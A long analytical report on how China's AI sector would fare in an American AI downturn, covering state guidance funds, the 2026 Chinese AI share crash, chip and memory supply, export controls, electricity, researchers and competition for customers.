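1. The national fund starts with 100 billion yuan ($14 billion).
2. It invests in three regional funds, for the areas around Beijing, Shanghai and Hong Kong.
3. Each regional fund invests in smaller funds, which private venture capitalists usually run.
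4. The venture capitalists combine this money with other investors' and buy shares in start-ups.

The planners hope to draw in a trillion yuan from regional governments and private investors, or ten yuan for every yuan of central money. A downturn would lower that ratio. If the other investors halved their contributions, start-ups would get a total of six yuan for every central yuan instead of 11.

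The national funds can nominally wait 15 to 20 years for a return, but Wang finds that by the time the money reaches a company, the investors often want a return within three to five years. Local officials change posts every three to five years and want results before their next review, and private fund managers have to repay their own investors. Local officials also often require a company to bring investment back to their area, so a start-up may have to open a local office or factory when it would rather spend the money on research.

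Many of them also insist on a way to get their money back. More than 80% of Chinese venture and private-equity deals include a clause that makes the company buy back the investor's shares, with interest, if it misses a target such as a date for listing on a stock exchange. In about two-thirds of cases the founder is personally liable. If a fund pays 100 million yuan for a stake, at 8% simple annual interest, and the company fails to list within four years, the company owes the fund 132 million yuan. If the company can't pay and the founder is liable, the fund can pursue the founder's savings. Founders who can't pay either may end up on a national blacklist of debtors.

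These clauses could make a downturn worse. When share sales stop, start-ups miss their listing dates and owe their investors money just when they can't raise any. Guidance from China's highest court gives investors only six months to claim this money, so an investor who waits longer risks losing the right to it. Cytera expected state banks to extend loans to weak AI projects, but a private manager investing state money has good reason to demand repayment.

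### What the state pays for

Rhodium Group finds that state money goes mostly to chips and servers, while model developers depend on private investors and share sales. The sizes Wang lists for the main national funds fit that finding.

| Fund | Year | Size (billion yuan) | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip fund, first phase | 2014 | 139 | Chipmakers and their suppliers |
| Chip fund, second phase | 2019 | 204 | Chipmakers and their suppliers |
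| Chip fund, third phase | 2024 | 344 | AI chips and chipmaking equipment |
| National AI fund | 2025 | 60 | Early-stage AI companies |
| National venture capital fund | 2025 | 100 | Start-ups in AI, chips, quantum technology and medicine |

The chip fund, known in China as the Big Fund, is more than 11 times the size of the AI fund and provided some of the AI fund's money. The chip fund helped build SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, and YMTC, which makes memory chips. The AI fund has to cover robots, self-driving vehicles, computing and data as well as models.

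In June 2026, Bloomberg reported that China was preparing to spend 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years on a national network of data centres, in which at least 80% of the chips would be Chinese. Trivium China's *China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) points out that officials had given the same number in January 2025 as a projection of total investment, so some of it may be private money. It comes to about $60 billion a year, which Trivium calls "peanuts" beside the $760 billion it expects American hyperscalers to spend in 2026. ByteDance alone plans to spend up to $70 billion this year, according to a Bloomberg report that Moody's cites in Crowdfund Insider's *Chinese Tech Giants Ramp Up AI Spending But Trail US Peers*.

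Guidance funds make China's AI investment larger than it first appears. Private investors put $12.4 billion into Chinese AI in 2025 and $285.9 billion into American AI, according to Stanford figures in CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S.* *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, Stanford SCCEI's summary of research by Martin Beraja and three other economists, estimates that government funds invested $912 billion over about a decade, with 23% going to AI companies. The AI share averages about $21 billion a year. Adding that to the private total for 2025 would bring China to about $33 billion, still less than an eighth of the American figure. This total is rough because the government figure covers earlier years and uses a broad definition of an AI company.

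Some state money does reach model developers. In May, StepFun, a developer in Shanghai, was close to completing a $2.5 billion funding round, according to the Taiwanese financial site cnyes. The investors included Tencent and Hong Kong's state investment company, which was making its first direct investment in a developer of general-purpose language models. But Kyle Chan told Congress in April that limited capital, along with export controls, was a reason Chinese start-ups were short of compute. Lee thinks state capital suits long projects such as data centres, power grids and chip development, but notes that it can't make customers pay for AI.

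### What China can afford

The Chinese government also has less money coming in. Wright (2026) estimates in *China's Financial and Fiscal Decay* that taxes, other government income and land sales brought in 25.8 trillion yuan in 2025, almost 1.1 trillion less than the year before. That fall was larger than the year's total estimated investment in hardware for AI and robotics. Land sales earned 4.15 trillion yuan, less than half as much as in 2021. Guidance funds get much of their money from taxes and land sales, so they're exposed to falls in both. Local governments created an average of 238 funds a year from 2013 to 2018 but 115 a year after that, partly because the economy slowed and partly because the rules became stricter.

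Bank lending has slowed too, with new loans falling from more than 24 trillion yuan a year in early 2023 to 15.6 trillion in January 2026. Wright finds that a rising share goes to local governments' finance companies and state-owned businesses "simply to prevent them from collapsing". Local governments also pay for much of China's industrial policy, so some of the bodies that would have to rescue AI companies already depend on bank loans to survive.

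Even so, China's AI spending is small enough for the government to protect. The 932 billion yuan that Rhodium expects companies to spend on AI infrastructure in 2026 equals about 6% of annual new bank lending. The national AI fund equals 0.2% of the government's annual income. Wright thinks China can keep financing a wider deficit through its banks, though it increasingly has to choose what to spend on. If a downturn forced harder choices, the government would probably cut AI among the last.

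Some of the money must have gone into data centres in the wrong places, or into equipment that the best AI developers couldn't use. A national plan was supposed to steer data centres towards western provinces, where electricity is cheaper, but many of the more than 500 projects that promoters proposed in 2023 and 2024 were outside those provinces. Wang reports that since the 2023 boom many facilities have stood idle or run at 20–30% of capacity, and that developers have scrapped more than 100 projects. DeepSeek says it can't get enough good chips.

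### The crash of 2026

Chinese AI shares were much less steady than American ones, which suggests that state backing did not insulate Chinese AI from investors' moods. The Straits Times' *In China, the AI bubble has already burst* (2026), a Reuters analysis from 27 October, reports that the STAR50, a Shanghai index of leading AI and chip companies, had fallen 40% in less than four months, losing about $480 billion in market value. The American Nasdaq had set a record three weeks earlier and was down only 6%.

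Reuters found no obvious trigger. Traders mentioned high prices, tax bills and the threat that the United States or other countries would ban Chinese equipment from their data centres. Zhongji Innolight and Eoptolink, which make optical parts for data centres, lost about 60% from their summer highs, partly because Washington was moving towards such a ban. Their fall also shows that some Chinese AI companies depend directly on American data-centre construction, so they would lose business in an American slump even without a ban.

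Investors also worried about demand. *Why China's AI bubble is bursting* (Schwartz, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* argument that open-weight models had led to intense price competition, making it doubtful whether revenue could pay for ever more powerful models.

The fall in share prices didn't require a plateau, or even lower profits. At its high, the STAR50 traded at nearly 250 times its companies' earnings over the previous year, and in late October it still traded at about 100 times. A 40% fall in price would by itself have lowered the ratio only to about 150. If both highs came at about the same time and the companies in the index stayed much the same, their earnings must have grown by roughly half while their share prices fell, as often happens when a bubble bursts.

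State support had helped to inflate the bubble. Beraja and colleagues found that among AI companies with both government and private investors, 71% had received government money first, probably because private investors took the government's investment as a good sign. Wang describes how this worked for the robot maker Unitree. In 2023 the industry ministry named humanoid robots as a promising technology, and Unitree soon raised nearly 1 billion yuan from state-backed funds and private companies. When it went public in August 2026, small investors applied for 8,000 times as many shares as were available to them. The share price had halved by late October. Chen Wensheng, who owns a small business in Hainan, told Reuters that the apparent official support for companies like Unitree had encouraged him to buy.

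The authorities had tried to prevent a boom. They restricted borrowing to buy shares, and state-backed investors sold shares during rallies to slow them. But by October, according to Goldman Sachs, AI companies made up 42% of the value of Chinese shares listed on the mainland and in Hong Kong, compared with Allison's figure of just over 40% for the United States. China's stock market was therefore about as concentrated in AI as the American one, though Levite and Platias's description of China as an investor with a varied portfolio may be true of its industries.

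### Closing the market to newcomers

The crash came just as China was opening its stock market to AI developers. On 18 June the Shanghai exchange explained how developers with little revenue could sell shares (Shen, 2026, *Shanghai clarifies IPO path for cash-hungry AI labs racing against US*). Plans reported in July would loosen listing rules for AI companies without profits and set up city funds for technologies in which China depends on foreign suppliers (Nurmamat, 2026, *Shanghai to launch ‘choke point’ tech funds, relax some pre-profit listing rules*).

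Very few companies have been able to use the new rules. The mainland exchanges accepted 242 IPO applications in the first half of 2026, but only six from July to early November, according to Yicai Global's *China’s IPO Market Cools in Second Half Amid Tighter Scrutiny* (2026). Applications from another 43 companies, many in the chip industry, ended without a listing. Yicai's experts also blamed stricter checks and a difficult period for chipmakers, so the crash was not the only cause.

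The securities regulator may have made the shortage worse on purpose. EconoTimes' *Financial Times Reports China Regulator Told Banks to Pause IPOs* (2026) relays a report, based on three unnamed sources, that the regulator had told banks to pause new listings and large sales by existing shareholders. Reuters couldn't immediately confirm it. Such a pause would help support share prices, because fewer new shares would compete for investors' money. But it would also cut off funding for companies that need to sell shares to pay for research.

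Hong Kong was not an easy alternative. TMTPost's *港股IPO大撤单* describes companies that rushed to apply there and then withdrew at the last minute. One was a drug company that had been due to list on 9 November and returned investors' money, so the trouble had spread beyond AI. State backing can also become a liability when the official behind it loses power. On 4 December, Reuters reported that StepFun and Infinigence, an AI infrastructure company, had paused their plans to list in Hong Kong, according to cnyes. They paused because Shanghai's Communist Party secretary, Chen Jining, had fallen in an anti-corruption investigation, and regulators were examining technology investments he had supported.

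The American market was falling too, but a developer with fast-growing revenue could still raise money there, as Anthropic's record share sale showed. Alibaba also raised about $10.2 billion from a share sale during the summer. Money was scarce mainly for younger Chinese companies that had not yet listed.

### Support without new money for research

On 2 November, after the worst month for large Chinese shares in more than ten years, the government made it easier for companies to borrow to buy back their own shares, according to the Thai news site RYT9. It also reduced the collateral that investors must put up when they borrow to buy shares, after years of trying to restrain such borrowing.

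On 27 November the State Council, China's cabinet, called for the "national team" to do more. These are state-backed institutions, such as Central Huijin Investment, that buy shares when the market falls sharply, according to Yicai Global's *China Stocks Surge as State Council Vows Stronger Measures* (2026). It was the cabinet's second set of instructions on the market in a month, according to Liu Yang's *China’s State Council meeting calls for greater role by ‘national team’* (2026) in the state-run Global Times. Xinhua's *China's major stock indexes surge, chip shares rally* (2026) gives no sum for the planned support, but an index of all the companies on Shanghai's technology board rose 14.2% that day.

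One day of gains recovered only part of the losses. The CSI 300, which covers large companies in every industry, closed at 4,063, still 14% below the mid-August level given in China Economic Review's *STOCK MARKET REVIEW* (2026). The STAR50 needed a larger rise, because an index that has fallen 40% has to gain 67% to recover.

Buying shares also does little directly for research. If Central Huijin buys a chipmaker's shares on the exchange, the money goes to whoever sold them, not the chipmaker. The purchase helps the chipmaker only if the share price rises enough for the company to sell new shares or borrow against a higher valuation. An unlisted start-up has to wait until the exchanges accept new companies again.

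The large companies were better placed to keep spending. BOFIT found that Chinese investment in chips, information services and other advanced technologies rose sharply from January to July, although total investment fell. In September, about two months into the crash, Rhodium still expected AI capital expenditure to double in 2026. The likely reason is in Caixin Global's *Chinese cloud firms' AI spending to trail US peers* (2026), which reports Moody's finding that Chinese cloud companies have paid for much of their new spending from cash flow and reserves, with little debt. A fall in their share prices therefore doesn't immediately cut their budgets. But Moody's also expects their free cash flow to fall sharply in 2026 and 2027, and possibly turn negative at several of them. Those companies would then need outside money too, and might find it expensive.

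Chinese developers kept releasing models through the crash. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, and the model was closer to the best closed models than Kimi K3 had been in July. This is weak evidence that Chinese AI is protected from a downturn, since Moonshot had raised $2 billion in the spring, before shares fell. Any effect of the crash on Chinese models is more likely to appear in 2027, when developers need their next round of funding.

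### Earlier slumps

Investment in Chinese AI has fallen sharply before. In the second quarter of 2019, venture capital investment in China fell 77% from a year earlier, to $9.4 billion, according to the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy (2019) in Singapore. Investment in AI fell 63%, and the number of deals dropped from 55 to 30. The economy was slowing, the trade war with the United States had begun, and investors doubted start-ups' high valuations. Baidu, then one of China's best-known AI companies, reported its first loss since it listed in 2005.

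A longer slump followed. New financial rules in 2018 had already restricted the investment products that supplied much of China's private venture capital. In 2021 the government began a campaign against large internet companies. It fined Alibaba a record amount, and its investigation of the ride-hailing company DiDi forced DiDi to leave the New York exchange. Foreign investors withdrew as relations with Washington worsened. They took part in deals worth 54.8% of Chinese venture capital in 2018 but only about 20% in 2023. Wang reports that venture funds raised less in 2024 than in almost any other year of the past decade.

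State investors provided 82% of the new money that venture funds raised that year, a share that was so high largely because other investors had left. State money didn't fill the gap they left, and the total still fell to that low. The Chinese government has since discouraged foreign money further. In April 2026, Bloomberg reported that regulators had told several technology companies to refuse American investment unless they had official approval.

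Yet DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, just after the worst year for venture funding. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had paid for it from his private wealth, and Alibaba paid for its Qwen models from its other businesses. So the collapse in venture capital did not stop Chinese developers from catching up. Another collapse may do more harm, because research has become so expensive that even DeepSeek now needs outside investors.

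### Does waste build an industry?

Wang doesn't think the waste proves that the policy has failed. About 80,000 Chinese AI companies closed or deregistered in two years, and investors lost money on many of them. By mid-2023 the country had at least 130 large language models, many of them nearly identical. But competition among their developers cut the price of using a model by more than 90%. Customers of China's public clouds processed nearly five times as many tokens in the first half of 2025 as in all of 2024. The surviving companies learned to operate at low cost and began looking for customers abroad, as Chinese electric vehicle makers had done.

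Investments that lose money can still be good for the country. Caixin Global's *America risks an AI bubble while China risks falling behind* (2026) argues that most of the benefit from AI goes to the people and businesses that use it, so private investors put in less than would be best for everyone. A government can take those wider benefits into account when an investor can't. Research by Beraja and colleagues gives this some support. Companies backed by government funds had written less software beforehand than those backed by private funds, but their output then grew faster, rising 500% by 2023. That growth was from a low base, and according to the Stanford summary, it is unclear whether the innovation was worth the money.

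In *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution*, Guo and Xu (2026) think state funding can produce "shining stars" like DeepSeek but not a long series of innovations that build on each other, which requires customers who keep buying. American wages are high, so American companies gain a lot from automation. Chinese households have less to spend, prices are falling, and many people can't find work, so Guo and Xu expect too little demand for new AI products. They compare China to the Soviet Union, which could put a satellite into orbit but fell behind in computing.

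The Soviet Union's history suggests a risk for China but doesn't prove that China would fare the same way. China is far more open to trade, and its companies can sell abroad what they can't sell at home. Chinese people also already use AI heavily, but paid demand is weak, as Chinese developers' low revenue shows.

Wang thinks China has enough funding and that foreign governments could do more to slow its AI companies by restricting their access to customers. The economists Guo and Xu also see demand as the main obstacle. But they and Wang disagree about whether Chinese companies can find enough customers, which would be harder in a worldwide downturn.

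Waste may also harm AI research more than it harmed manufacturing. A local government that funds another battery factory can usually buy more machines, but Chinese developers compete for a limited supply of advanced chips. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, called the rush to build language models a significant waste, particularly of computing power. If ten developers each train a similar model, those chips can't be used to train one better model. The price war can still spread Chinese AI widely, but it displaces some of the research China would need to take the lead in models.

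## Would a longer race let China overcome its chip shortage?

China will probably be able to make large numbers of good AI chips sometime in the 2030s, but not much sooner. A US slump could therefore help China, even without improving Chinese research, if it lasted long enough to delay the most important advances until China had the chips to compete for them.

### Why the date matters

In *Why America Wins*, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, expects an "intelligence explosion" in 2027 or 2028, when AI systems that do research speed up their own improvement. Compute limits how many experiments those systems can run, so the country with more chips should stay ahead. If the explosion doesn't come until the 2030s, the group says China "will be in a strong position".

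The group estimated that the United States had 75% of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and China 15%, and it expected little change through 2027. Google alone had about 15% of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI had 5–10%, and DeepSeek had barely 1%. If the Chinese government pooled two-thirds of the country's chips, or 10% of the world total, in a single project, it would still have less compute than the leading American company, which the group expected to hold 15–20%. This calculation favours China because it assumes leaky export controls and very fast pooling. Allison saw no sign of such a project.

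How long the American lead lasts depends on how strictly the United States enforces its export controls. If enforcement stays loose, the group expects a slight lead in 2027 to shrink to almost nothing by 2030. With strict enforcement, a strong lead could last until 2035 or beyond. Under loose enforcement, a three-year delay would therefore be enough for the United States to lose its advantage. A slump could plausibly cause a delay that long, since even the milder slowdown that Whitfill and colleagues modelled delayed AI's ability to complete month-long tasks by four years.

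Nobody knows when AI will start to dramatically speed up its own development. Epoch AI forecasts a large effect "within a few years," which could mean before or after 2030.

### What SMIC and Huawei can make

An AI chip consists mainly of a logic die, which does the arithmetic, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supply the data. US export controls make both hard for China to get. According to RAND, restrictions on the most advanced chipmaking machines began in 2018, on AI chips in 2022 and on HBM in December 2024. The controls also bar the Taiwanese company TSMC, which makes the best logic dies, from making advanced AI chips for Chinese customers. TSMC still made about 3 million dies for Huawei, which ordered them through another company. RAND estimates that these dies gave China as much computing power as a million of Nvidia's H100 chips.

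The restricted machines print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, has to use older machines and print the finest patterns in several passes, which is slower and more expensive. SMIC's best process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, according to Epoch AI, while the TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits 224 million.

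SMIC also has to throw away many of the dies it makes. A single defect can ruin a die, so large dies fail more often than small ones. A common approximation is:

share of working dies = e^(−D × A)

D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the area of the die in square centimetres. With 0.2 defects per square centimetre, for example, about 26% of 6.65 cm² dies would work, compared with 45% of 4 cm² dies. Huawei shrank its dies by about this much between the Ascend 910C, its 2025 chip, and the new Ascend 950. Epoch AI thinks it probably did so to get more working dies from SMIC, although each smaller die does less work.

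Memory is an even tighter limit. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and that only a sixth of them will use Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower, non-HBM memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
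| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Huawei designed its 950PR chip around the shortage. A chip can process a user's question with fairly slow memory, but it needs fast memory to generate the answer, because it has to fetch the model's weights again for each token. Huawei therefore sells the 950PR for processing questions and saves its scarce high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for the 950DT.

The 1.5 million Huawei chips have the combined computing power of 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of the 23 million H100 equivalents Nvidia will ship. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM before the 2024 ban, but Epoch AI expects that supply to run out this year. If Huawei then had only Chinese HBM, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even the estimate for Chinese HBM may be too high. In *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*,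 Downing (2026) reported in late November that no Chinese maker was yet producing HBM in volume, and that Huawei had not named the supplier of the HBM in its chips.

Chinese developers also find Huawei's chips harder to use. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on them, it couldn't complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, so it went back to Nvidia. Developers with no alternative will gradually find and fix the faults in Huawei's software, so this problem may shrink faster than the shortage of memory. Demand is strong despite these difficulties. Huawei has put off selling its AI chips abroad because it can't make enough for China, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026).

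### Buying, smuggling and renting

China gets most of its compute in other ways. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the country's total, from every source that could be found, at the equivalent of about 2.8 million H100s, an eighth of the world total. The true figure could be from 1.8 million to 4.8 million.

| Source | H100-equivalents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Rented in data centres abroad | 1,026,000 | 36% |
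| Chinese brands | 904,000 | 32% |
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 16% |

Huawei's 910B and 910C provide more than three-quarters of the compute from Chinese brands, and many of those chips contain TSMC dies and South Korean memory. Without foreign factories, China could have built only a small part of the 2.8 million.

Smuggling is especially hard to measure. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a central estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of the compute physically in China. The paper starts from indictments and news reports, which cover almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling, and compares the result with the number of dealers selling banned chips inside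 China.

Legal sales could become much larger. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell China its H200, which McGuire, in *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, calls the most powerful AI chip ever approved for sale there. The US government takes 25% of the revenue. A *Fortune* commentary, *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), reports that regulators approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced chips to Chinese buyers including Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu. If these were all H200s, which do arithmetic about as fast as H100s, their total computing power would roughly equal that of Huawei's whole output for 2026.

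Chips approved for sale don't always reach China, however. ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026) reported in June that Huawei was overtaking Nvidia in the Chinese market. The Chinese government wants companies to buy Chinese chips, and it restricted imports of an earlier Nvidia chip, the H20, after Washington had allowed sales to resume. So China is prolonging its own shortage in the hope of ending its dependence on foreign chips later.

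The largest source, renting, is now under threat. Alibaba and ByteDance have trained models in data centres in Southeast Asia, where they can use Nvidia chips that they couldn't legally import. In November 2026, BIS (2026), the US agency that runs export controls, issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from getting round the restrictions in this way. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it took effect on 19 November and works as follows:

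- An exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows that they will go into a data centre that provides significant compute to companies with headquarters in China.
- "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is only about 760 H100s. Linked data centres count as one.
- Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above this level have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or face restrictions on future shipments.
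- Most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a licence, unless the buyer is American.

The threshold is tiny compared with the million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies may be renting, so strict enforcement could cut off much of that compute. But the rule controls chip shipments, not rentals, so a data centre that already has all the chips it needs may have little reason to turn Chinese customers away. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 that would let the government license remote access directly, but the Senate has not passed it.

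### Plenty of electricity

China is far ahead in electricity. It added about 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, compared with about 51 in the United States. Much of China's new capacity was wind and solar, which on average produce far less than their maximum, but the difference is still very large. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes how this expansion could help China narrow the gap in AI.

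China's ample electricity supply helps it little while it is short of chips. If each of Huawei's 1.5 million chips needs 2 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, together they would need 3 gigawatts, less than 1% of the generating capacity that China added in 2024. Nvidia will sell about 5.9 million chips this year. At the same 2 kilowatts each, they would need about 12 gigawatts, nearly a quarter of what the United States added in 2024, although some of the chips will go to other countries. A shortage of power could therefore hold back American companies long before it held back Chinese ones.

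Huawei's data centre at Horinger, for example, is in Inner Mongolia, where energy is abundant. The AI part of the site can supply its computers with up to 286 megawatts. Yet Cottier and Bye estimate in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) that it has only 7% of the computing power of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. They expect it to remain far behind until at least 2028.

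Cheap power makes weak chips more useful. RAND calculates that China might need 300,000 Ascend 910Cs to match 100,000 of Nvidia's B200s, and China can more easily supply the extra electricity. But it doesn't have enough of the weaker chips. China also has fewer data centres than its power supply would allow. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count just over 24 gigawatts of data centre capacity in China, less than the IEA's figure of 28.

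If Chinese factories could make tens of millions of chips a year in the 2030s, China's electricity supply would become a real advantage. A US slump would weaken that advantage for a while, though, because American companies would build fewer data centres and so need less new power.

### Where the researchers are

China trains more leading AI researchers than the United States, but the United States employs more. MacroPolo, a research group at the Paulson Institute, studied researchers with papers at NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences. In 2022, 47% of them had taken their first degree in China and 18% in the United States. That year 42% worked in the United States and 28% in China, compared with 59% and 11% in 2019.

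China's growing share of researchers seems to come more from people who stay than from people who return. The Carnegie Endowment found that 87 of 100 leading Chinese researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 were still at American institutions in 2025. The Hoover Institution traced the careers of about 200 DeepSeek researchers in 2025 and found that more than half had never studied or worked outside China. A US slump might send some researchers home, but China no longer depends on them to build a strong team.

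The AI Futures Project doubts that talent can make up for a shortage of chips, because new methods spread quickly between companies and researchers need compute to test their ideas. China produces twice as many PhDs in science and engineering as the United States, but American companies can recruit from the whole world. In the group's model, if AI gave a developer 1,000 times as many researchers, all as good as the best humans, but no more compute, research would go only 25 times as fast. The group concludes that having two to four times as much talent would hardly help China.

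That conclusion is too strong. If the returns to extra researchers diminish at a constant rate, and if doubling both researchers and compute doubles the speed of research, the group's result implies roughly this relationship:

speed of research = researchers^0.47 × compute^0.53

China's fourfold advantage in researchers would then make its research 1.9 times as fast, but the sevenfold American advantage in compute would make American research 2.8 times as fast, so the United States would still be ahead. If a long slump cut the compute advantage to about 3.4 to one, the two countries would be level. These figures are only an illustration, and the group grants China a fourfold advantage in talent only for the sake of argument.

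### When Chinese chips could catch up

The forecasts differ by about ten years, partly because they measure different things.

| Forecaster | What would happen | When |
|---|---|---|
| Futurum | Chinese AI chips and advanced memory break free of foreign technology | 2027–2028 |
| AI Futures Project, loose enforcement | China makes significant amounts of AI chips itself | Early 2030s |
| AI Futures Project, strict enforcement | China no longer needs foreign chips | Late 2030s |
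| Epoch AI | Huawei catches up with Nvidia | Not by 2030 |

Futurum's *Escape Velocity* cites almost fourteenfold growth in Huawei's AI chip revenue between the third quarter of 2023 and the end of 2025. But Futurum lists TSMC as a source of the dies in Huawei's 910C chip, so some of that growth depended on a foreign factory. Epoch AI forecasts that Huawei's chips will stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. This forecast has better support because it tracks the supply of memory and the planned improvements to each chip. China's own extreme ultraviolet chipmaking machines probably won't be ready before 2030. Huawei also plans to stack layers of logic to fit in more transistors, but its first AI chip made this way is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia's.

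Huawei's output could rise quickly once China makes enough memory. On optimistic assumptions, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could produce the equivalent of 12–18 million H100s in 2030, compared with about 1 million in 2028 if it used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory. But Nvidia should be producing the equivalent of nearly 100 million a year by 2028. Epoch AI's *AI chips* finds that the computing power of new chips worldwide doubles every nine months. If Nvidia's output grew that fast from 2028 to 2030, Huawei's would be only 2–3% as large in 2030.

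Suppose a slump kept Nvidia's output at its 2028 level, while Huawei's reached 15 million in 2030 and then doubled every year. In 2030, two years into the slump, Nvidia would still produce about seven times as much as Huawei. Huawei would overtake Nvidia in 2033, after Nvidia had gone five years without growing. China would need even longer to match the stock of chips that American companies had already bought.

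### If foreign suppliers slow down too

An American slump would also hurt China's foreign suppliers, but at first this might help Chinese buyers. The Russian technology site CNews reported in September that Chinese companies had raised the prices of new AI chips by up to 50% in two months as foreign memory became more expensive. If American companies bought fewer chips, memory prices would probably fall and Chinese chips would become cheaper to make. Data centres in Malaysia that lost American tenants would be more eager to rent to Chinese companies, if they could get licences. More second-hand Nvidia chips might also reach smugglers. A recession could add to the pressure on Washington to loosen export controls.

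The danger for China is losing supply. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises a study that found China 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in the chip supply. The study looked at events that would stop factories from delivering, such as a crisis over Taiwan. In a slump, the factories would remain, but their owners would have less money to build new ones. After a few years, China would have fewer new foreign chips to buy, rent or smuggle, and would depend more on SMIC and Chinese memory makers.

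By then, slower progress abroad would also give China a better chance of catching up. TSMC plans to move to a much denser process by 2028 and another by 2029, and it needs customers such as Nvidia to pay for them. If it postponed both, SMIC would not be as far behind. SMIC would still need better machines, and Chinese chip designers could buy cheaper foreign memory instead of using the Chinese suppliers that the government wants them to support.

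## Who would win customers if US companies pulled back?

Chinese companies would probably win most of the customers that American companies gave up, especially in poorer countries. They would earn little from many of these customers, though, and could lose them within a few years. Companies in Europe, South Korea and elsewhere might gain customers close to home, but none of them is near the frontier.

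### How customers would move

Another country could take the lead in AI use even if the US still had the best models. US companies would first lose the users who cost more to serve than they pay. In November 2025, for example, OpenAI offered people in India a free year of ChatGPT Go, its cheapest paid plan. If investors stopped covering its losses, OpenAI could hardly keep making such offers, and it might also charge businesses more.

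Those businesses would then look at alternatives. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, compares two models that had the same score on a common index in January 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost $4.81 per million tokens, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 cost $1.20.

Suppose a government helpline uses 10 billion tokens a year, and changing models would cost it $150,000 in new software and testing. At those prices, switching to Kimi would save it about $36,000 a year and take more than four years to pay for itself. If OpenAI doubled its price, the saving would rise to $84,000 and the switch would pay for itself in less than two years. To win the helpline back, OpenAI would have to offer a better model, because a lower price wouldn't be enough. Even if OpenAI gave its model away, the helpline would save only the $12,000 a year it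 was paying for Kimi, and switching back would take more than 12 years to pay for itself.

The price rise is the weak point in this story, because a slump could also leave hyperscalers with half-empty data centres, and they might cut prices to fill them. Many customers are also moving some of their work to Chinese models already, before any slump. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a Rhodium Group report by Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), describes companies that keep American models for difficult work and send routine tasks to cheaper Chinese ones. The cryptocurrency company Coinbase nearly halved its AI spending partly by doing this, while its use of tokens kept growing.

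Besides saving money, customers could switch to open-weight models to avoid losing access. Nobody can take back a model that a customer has already downloaded. Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 for all users days after its launch, when the discovery of a way around its safeguards led to an export-control shutdown. In a slump, customers would also have to worry that their American supplier might go bankrupt or withdraw from their country.

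How long China kept its new customers would depend on what they had built.

| What the customer has built | What it takes to change supplier |
|---|---|
| Software that sends questions to a model | Change a setting and test the answers |
| A model adapted to the customer's own data | Adapt and test another model |
| Records and working routines that rely on the model | Rewrite software and retrain staff |
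| A data centre full of one company's chips | Buy new chips and rewrite the software that runs on them |

The Chatham House scenario of a lasting Chinese gain assumes that customers have built most of these layers, but most users of Chinese models have built only the first one or two. Goujon and colleagues think lock-in is hard to achieve with models alone, since many companies already run several at once. They expect the Chinese government to push for sales of Chinese applications, devices and data centres too, but they expect a shortage of chips to leave Chinese cloud companies with little capacity to compete abroad before 2030. A slump in the next few years would therefore bring China customers mainly at the layers that are easiest to leave.

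The lead in open-weight models has already changed twice. European models, nearly all from the French company Mistral, were the most popular at the start of 2024. Meta's Llama models then took over, and Chinese models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025. Hugging Face (2026), which runs the main website for sharing open models, finds that interest in a new model lasts about six weeks on average.

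### What downloads and tokens measure

The most common evidence that China leads in use is its share of downloads from Hugging Face. The company reported in March 2026 that Chinese models had accounted for 41% of downloads over the previous year. Goujon and colleagues give the same figure for 2025, with 31% for American models. They count downloads only in the first year after a model's release, so they leave out some downloads of older American models that people still use. The Decoder reported a similar count, with 44% for China and 28% for the United States.

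Download counts don't measure how many people use a model. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) explains that Hugging Face counts any request for a model's files as a download. A company whose testing system fetches the same small model every night adds 365 downloads a year and perhaps no users, while a bank that downloads a model once and runs it for a million customers adds one download.

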